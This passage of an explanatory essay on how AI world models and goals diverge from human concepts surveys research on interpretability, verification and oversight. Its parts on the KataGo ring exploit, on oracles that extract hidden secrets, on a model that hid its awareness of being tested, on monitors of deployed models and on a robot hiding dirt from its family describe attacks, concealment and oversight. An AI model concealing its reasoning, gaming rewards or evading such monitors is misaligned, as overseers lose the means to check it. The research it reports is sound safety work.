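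Later measurements weaken the claim that models steadily converge as they become more capable. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the trend doesn't continue for recent language models, because those that do better on reasoning tests don't agree more with vision networks. Richer captions raised the agreement, but it levelled off below the agreement between networks of the same type. Noise in the captions complicates all such comparisons. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that when each scene had a single caption, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters agreed with vision networks better than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the study. On one set of videos, the encoder ranked behind a family of larger models after correction for the noise.

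There is also evidence that networks trained separately on pictures and text organise their representations in similar ways. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a system that writes captions although its networks were never trained on captioned pictures. The researchers left a vision network unchanged and used 30,000 captioned pictures to fit one linear map from its representations to those of a text network. A language model trained only on text then turned the result into words. For one picture it wrote "A little kid eating a chocolate donut", where a person had written that a little girl was eating a chocolate doughnut. The researchers chose which examples to show, but a single linear map could hardly work if the two representations were organised very differently. Larger text networks did not always do better. In a matching test,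 accuracy rose from 0.335 to 0.400 as the text network grew from 11 to 109 million parameters, then fell to 0.376 at 335 million, though the researchers trained each size only once.

All these tests compare networks with each other. Language models learn from human writing, so agreement with them is indirect evidence of agreement with people. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also compares models with people, and finds that what vision and language models have in common reflects subtle distinctions that match human judgements.

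### Picking the odd one out

Researchers can compare people and networks more directly using sets of three pictures. People pick the odd one out. For a network, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar representations and count the third as its choice. Nobody has to name anything, so the task shows which things people and networks treat as alike.

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) compared many vision networks with people in this way. A network's size and design made almost no difference to how well it matched human choices, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well but did worse with sports equipment and things associated with royalty. A linear transformation fitted to some human answers improved the match on other sets of human answers. The networks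 therefore already contained much of the necessary information, but with the wrong emphasis.

Models that learn from language seem to come closer to human concepts. In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from a language model and a model that also processes images. They summarised each model's choices with 66 dimensions, many easy to interpret and similar to the dimensions behind human choices.

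But a model can give the same answers as people for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, found that human choices depend mainly on what things are, while an image network relied more on how they look. Such a network will group a white cup with a white plate, as a person would, but may also include a white rabbit because it is the same colour.

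*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes an attempt to remove this difference. The researchers first adjusted one vision network until it imitated people's odd-one-out choices. They used it to generate a much larger set of human-like choices, then retrained other networks on that set. The retrained networks matched people better on both fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, and broad ones, such as between animals and vehicles. They also tended to be uncertain where people were, learned new categories better from a few examples, and performed better when the data differed from their training data.

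The improvement suggests that human-like similarities are useful. It also means that the original networks, which were already very capable, hadn't learned all of these similarities. The researchers had to add the missing ones from human data.

### Superhuman Go and a ring of stones

Go is a good test of whether superhuman skill implies human concepts. Players take turns placing stones, and a connected group stays on the board as long as it has at least one *liberty*, an empty point next to it. Beginners learn to watch for groups running out of liberties. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. It also searches with the real rules of Go, so unlike MuZero it can't mispredict the position that follows a move.

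In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then slowly encircled the ring of surrounding stones from outside. KataGo did not respond until it was too late, and lost the whole ring. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it played ordinary Go badly. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed high until shortly before the capture.

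Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help, the *Financial Times* reported in 2023.

KataGo must have something like the concept of an endangered group, because it couldn't beat professionals without one. But its version fails when the group forms a ring, a detail that doesn't matter in the human concept. Such rings had almost never appeared in the games KataGo played against itself, so the error had little effect on its results in training.

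The failure has been hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Add positions with ring-shaped groups to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Train KataGo against a series of attackers, nine rounds in all | 81% |
| Train a new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

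Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Adding examples seems to have taught KataGo to recognise particular dangerous rings rather than the general concept, so a lack of examples probably wasn't its only problem. The vision transformer's defeat also suggests that the original network's design wasn't the main cause.

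An attacker that could play thousands of games against one human champion might find blind spots in the champion's play too. But the program Pelrine played against kept losing to the same trick, which a human professional would notice after a game or two.

### Which differences capability removes

There is a stronger case that greater capability makes an agent's model accurate than that it makes the model human-like, and the case for accuracy depends more on the range of the agent's tasks than on its skill. MuZero and KataGo reached superhuman strength at one task with models or judgements that fail in unfamiliar positions. An agent that has to pursue many long goals in changing conditions can make far fewer such errors and still succeed. Language-model agents already do far more varied work than a game program, so failures like the lost taxi's should become rarer as these agents improve.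 This argument doesn't extend to rare events or to facts that don't affect any goal the agent has to achieve.

Whether an agent uses human concepts seems to depend more on what it learned from than on how capable it is. Training on human writing or human judgements made networks more human-like, while size alone did little for vision networks. A language model may therefore have a good concept of "clean" because people have written about cleaning, but further training by reward alone would not specifically preserve it. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to expect agents to learn human concepts like "rug" and "dust", because these would help any good predictor of what happens in a house. It gives less reason to expect this for concepts whose boundaries depend on what people care about.

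Capability also makes some of the remaining differences more serious. A very capable robot would probably know that the dust was in the neighbour's garden, so people could at least ask it where the dust had gone. But if its goal still referred only to the floor, the same knowledge would help it put dust where the family would never look.

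## Remedies that apply across the cases

Most of the remedies described so far each address one kind of failure. Varied training levels and lists of possible rewards helped agents in simple games, limits on an agent's beliefs address the one-dial assistant, and retraining on human judgements changed which things vision networks treat as alike. Five other approaches are more general. A world model that differs from ours can lead to a goal expressed in its terms, and that goal can lead to a misaligned action. Each approach tries to prevent one of these steps, or at least to show people where the danger lies.

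### Checking plans against a model that people can read

People could check an agent's plans with a separate world model instead of changing the agent's own. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that add three parts to the AI. A *world model* predicts what the AI's outputs would cause. A *safety specification* defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* looks for a proof that the output meets the specification, or for an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. An output has to pass the verifier before it can affect the world.

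Household robots are one of their examples. Suppose a cleaning robot's own network can't distinguish dust in the bin from dust in the neighbour's garden. If the separate world model tracks where dust goes, and the specification forbids leaving it outdoors, the verifier will reject any plan to tip dust over the fence. This works even if the robot has strange concepts and a badly translated goal, because the verifier checks only its actions.

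This works only if the separate model is better than the robot's. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can read, much like the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law. At level 3, experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it is consistent with the laws of physics. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know the operating conditions well. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program people can inspect.

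Critics object that the real world is too complicated for this. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that passes the verifier should meet the specification for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so even a very good model gives a weak guarantee for a long task.

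They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate world model must be possible. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them explicit. The point about assumptions is fair. The first argument shows only that some accurate model can exist, but the verifier needs one whose variables people understand. The SmartVault's predictor was accurate without meeting that requirement.

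Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest having the model list a range of things a person might do and requiring the agent's plan to be safe in every case. But a robot that has to allow for every step a guest might take may hardly move.

The specification may be harder to write than the world model. It could use neural networks that have learned human concepts such as "harm", but the verifier would then prove only that a plan avoids what the network classifies as harm, so the specification would have the same ontology mismatch. Hand-written rules avoid this problem but cover only what their writers thought of. Someone who has never considered the neighbour's garden will leave it out of both the rules and the world model.

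The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). In November 2025, ARIA announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems that use its modelling and verification tools, and broaden the tools themselves (ARIA, 2025). David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected.

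According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the current aim is to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls. This is a sensible place to start because defining what a program should do is much easier than defining what makes a house clean enough. Success there would be weaker evidence that the approach can work for a household robot or an assistant that gives advice.

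### Putting a network's activity into words

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to examine and train it to accept that model's activity as part of a prompt. They run the original model on some text and copy its activity partway through the network, as one vector v for each token. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each vector and an ordinary question, such as "What is this person's favorite food?" At each placeholder, they scale v to the same length as the oracle's own activity h and add it:

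h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in words. It learns to do this from about a million examples, which include questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after a passage.

If an oracle works, it could show people that an agent's model lacks an important distinction, or that the agent is pursuing an old goal, in time for them to step in, but it doesn't change the agent itself.

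Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. For models that gave hints about a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal activity. For models that followed hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered about 14% of the questions about that person, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly answered 35%.

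These scores are low, but it matters that the answers weren't in the prompts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may do well by reconstructing the text the model was reading and answering from that, a problem called *text inversion*. Such an oracle would be much like the SmartVault's human simulator, and would miss whatever a reader of the text would miss. The results on secret words and invented people suggest that the oracles can sometimes find information that isn't in the text. However, their training questions didn't require this, so they may still rely on the text when the text and the activations point to different answers.

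The oracles are also often wrong, and they usually give an answer even when they have little evidence. The tests used models with one implanted secret, which may be easier to find than a goal that developed during ordinary training. An oracle also has to answer in human language, so if a network's concept has no human name, the oracle may give the nearest familiar word and hide the mismatch it was supposed to reveal.

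A later method doesn't need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a vector of activity in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Both models are rewarded for how closely the reconstruction matches the original, so there is no human evaluator whose mistakes they could learn to copy. But the reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so it could become a private code, like the one that defeated some entries in ARC's contest.

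In practice, the descriptions read as plausible explanations and became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported these findings.

Anthropic now relies on such tools to some extent. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work. That has proved difficult, but translating network activity into text has worked well enough that Anthropic bases monitors for deployed models on it. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. The need for them may grow as models improve, because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of its thinking.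 Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Supervising concepts as well as actions

Training by reward scores an agent's results but doesn't specify what its concepts should mean. In the video game Pong, for example, trained agents often follow the opponent's movements instead of the ball and do badly after small changes to the game. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (*GRAIL*, 2026) tried to prevent this kind of problem by training an agent's concepts directly.

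One of the games was Kangaroo, in which the player climbs ladders between platforms to reach a child at the top. The agent follows readable rules, such as "move right if the player is left of a ladder". For each concept in the rules, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). If these networks learned from reward alone, the network for "left of" could learn to detect "right of" instead.

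GRAIL therefore asks a language model to write a short program for what each phrase usually means. During training, it compares the program's output with the network's on a 49 × 49 grid of positions and adds a penalty for disagreement:

L = L_RL + (1 − γt/T) · c · L_CA

L_RL is the ordinary training loss, L_CA is the disagreement and c is its weight. The factor in brackets shrinks the penalty as step t approaches the final step T, and removes it by the end if γ is 1. The penalty mainly affects the agent's world model, by giving it concepts that people would recognise. It also affects the goal indirectly, because the agent's rules use the same concepts.

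The table shows average scores in versions of two games without enemies.

| Where the concepts came from | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's definitions | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude's definitions | 3,625 | 981 |

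In Kangaroo, neither reward nor a general definition was enough on its own, but agents trained with both nearly matched the experts. The general definitions failed because being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In an ablation on Kangaroo, the agents improved as their concepts moved away from the language model's version. In Seaquest, a game about rescuing divers, agents trained on reward alone did almost as well as the experts, so the extra supervision made little difference.

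Some of the learned concepts were wrong even though the agents scored reasonably well. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" was sometimes true of positions next to an unrelated ladder on another platform. "On the ladder" favoured the top platform even when the agent applied it to a ladder lower down. Shindo and colleagues think this happened because reaching the top earned a large reward. If so, the reward changed the agent's description of where things were, as well as its choice of where to go. These errors typically appeared when c was too small. Setting c too high ties the agent to a definition that doesn't suit the game.

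The researchers then kept the concepts fixed, put the enemies back and added an ordinary neural network that shared control with the rules. In Kangaroo, the GRAIL agent with Claude's definitions had the highest score (8,155) but reached the child only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the agent with the experts' concepts. In Seaquest, the agent with the experts' concepts had the highest score (4,706) but never completed a rescue of all the divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o's definitions completed about one per game. So an agent with good human concepts can still pursue points at the expense of the intended goal, although the added network may explain some of this.

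GRAIL also had to be given the list of concepts and the rules, and it relied on the game's memory for the objects' positions. To use it for a cleaning robot, a designer would have to know in advance to include "hidden dirt" in the list.

### Keeping the goal uncertain and asking

An agent might do less harm if it didn't take its stated goal literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and keeping to dirt paths, but tests this reward only on maps with grass and dirt. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the reward literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava.

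Let R̃ be the reward the designer wrote, M the environment the designer had in mind, and R a possible true reward. The robot calculates

P(R | R̃, M) ∝ P(R̃ | R, M) P(R)

The term P(R̃ | R, M) is high if a robot that pursued R̃ in M would score well under R. M contained no lava, so a reward that makes lava terrible explains the designer's choice of R̃ as well as one that makes it harmless. The robot therefore stays uncertain whether lava is harmful, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

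This remedy addresses the agent's goal but not its world model, so the agent can be uncertain only about things it can represent. If its model did not distinguish lava from red soil, it would walk into lava confidently. A cautious agent will also avoid harmless new things unless it can ask about them.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can discover hidden goals by asking. In their example, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot empties the current account straight away and triggers overdraft fees. They call a stated goal misaligned if some plan achieves it without achieving everything the person wants.

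The researchers created 500 planning problems in five areas and withheld between one and five goals from the models. Each model received an accurate description of the situation, a person's mistaken version of it, and the plan that person expected. It then had to identify all the goals, including the missing ones. None of the models asked a question first, but the prompt had told them to name the goals. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions, had a DeepSeek model that knew the goals answer them in place of a person, and then asked for the goals again.

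The table gives the percentage of problems in which the model listed exactly the right goals, with the same wording of the request in both experiments.

| Task | Gemma, without asking | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, without asking | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Serving snacks | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Delivering packages | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Directing rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
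| Directing satellites | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal with blocks but made little difference to its other results, and Qwen did worse after asking in four of the five areas. One reason is that the answers they received encouraged the models to add goals the person didn't have. On average, Qwen did this in 11% of its responses without asking and in 36% after asking.

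The replies from the DeepSeek model make these results hard to interpret. Sometimes it listed the hidden goals, so the model asking questions had nothing left to infer, and sometimes it mixed false statements with correct ones. The experiment may therefore overestimate or underestimate how much asking real people would help. The models asking questions were also fairly small open models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

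The main limitation for ontology mismatch is that the person and the model described the world with the same set of possible facts and differed only in which they treated as true. This was a reasonable choice for Sikes and Sreedharan, who were studying false beliefs, but it means that the model already had a term for every hidden goal. An agent without a concept of hidden dirt wouldn't ask about it, and might not be able to interpret an answer that mentioned it.

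### Teaching people the machine's concepts

The remaining approach is to bring human understanding closer to the agent's model. All four grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' AlphaZero study did better on new puzzles after seeing the program's moves. The grandmasters learned from examples, so the researchers didn't have to name AlphaZero's concepts or translate them into existing chess terms.

Teaching people the reasons behind an agent's choices could help them judge plans they would otherwise have to take on trust. A player who understands why AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 can tell whether the move serves a purpose in a new position. But teaching people doesn't change the agent, so it prevents misaligned behaviour only if they use what they learn to reject a bad plan or correct the agent's training.

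People can also learn where a machine's concept fails, as Kellin Pelrine did with KataGo's weakness in handling rings of stones, which was not evident from the program's excellent results.

The study was small and used only teachable concepts, and some of the players' improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. Chess is also a favourable case, because winning means the same thing for AlphaZero and the grandmasters. When people learn a concept from an AI that manages a company or a power grid, they may have no independent way to check whether the concept serves their interests.

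People may not need to learn all of a machine's concepts if they can agree on a division of labour. *Constituting What Counts* proposes an interface in which people define the things that persist through time, such as a floor or a bin, and the AI infers the events that happen to them. It argues that people should have the first role because they are accountable for the result, not because machines are incapable of it. In the family's house, the robot could then report in terms everyone understood that dust had moved from the floor to the garden, but only if someone had included the garden among the things they defined.
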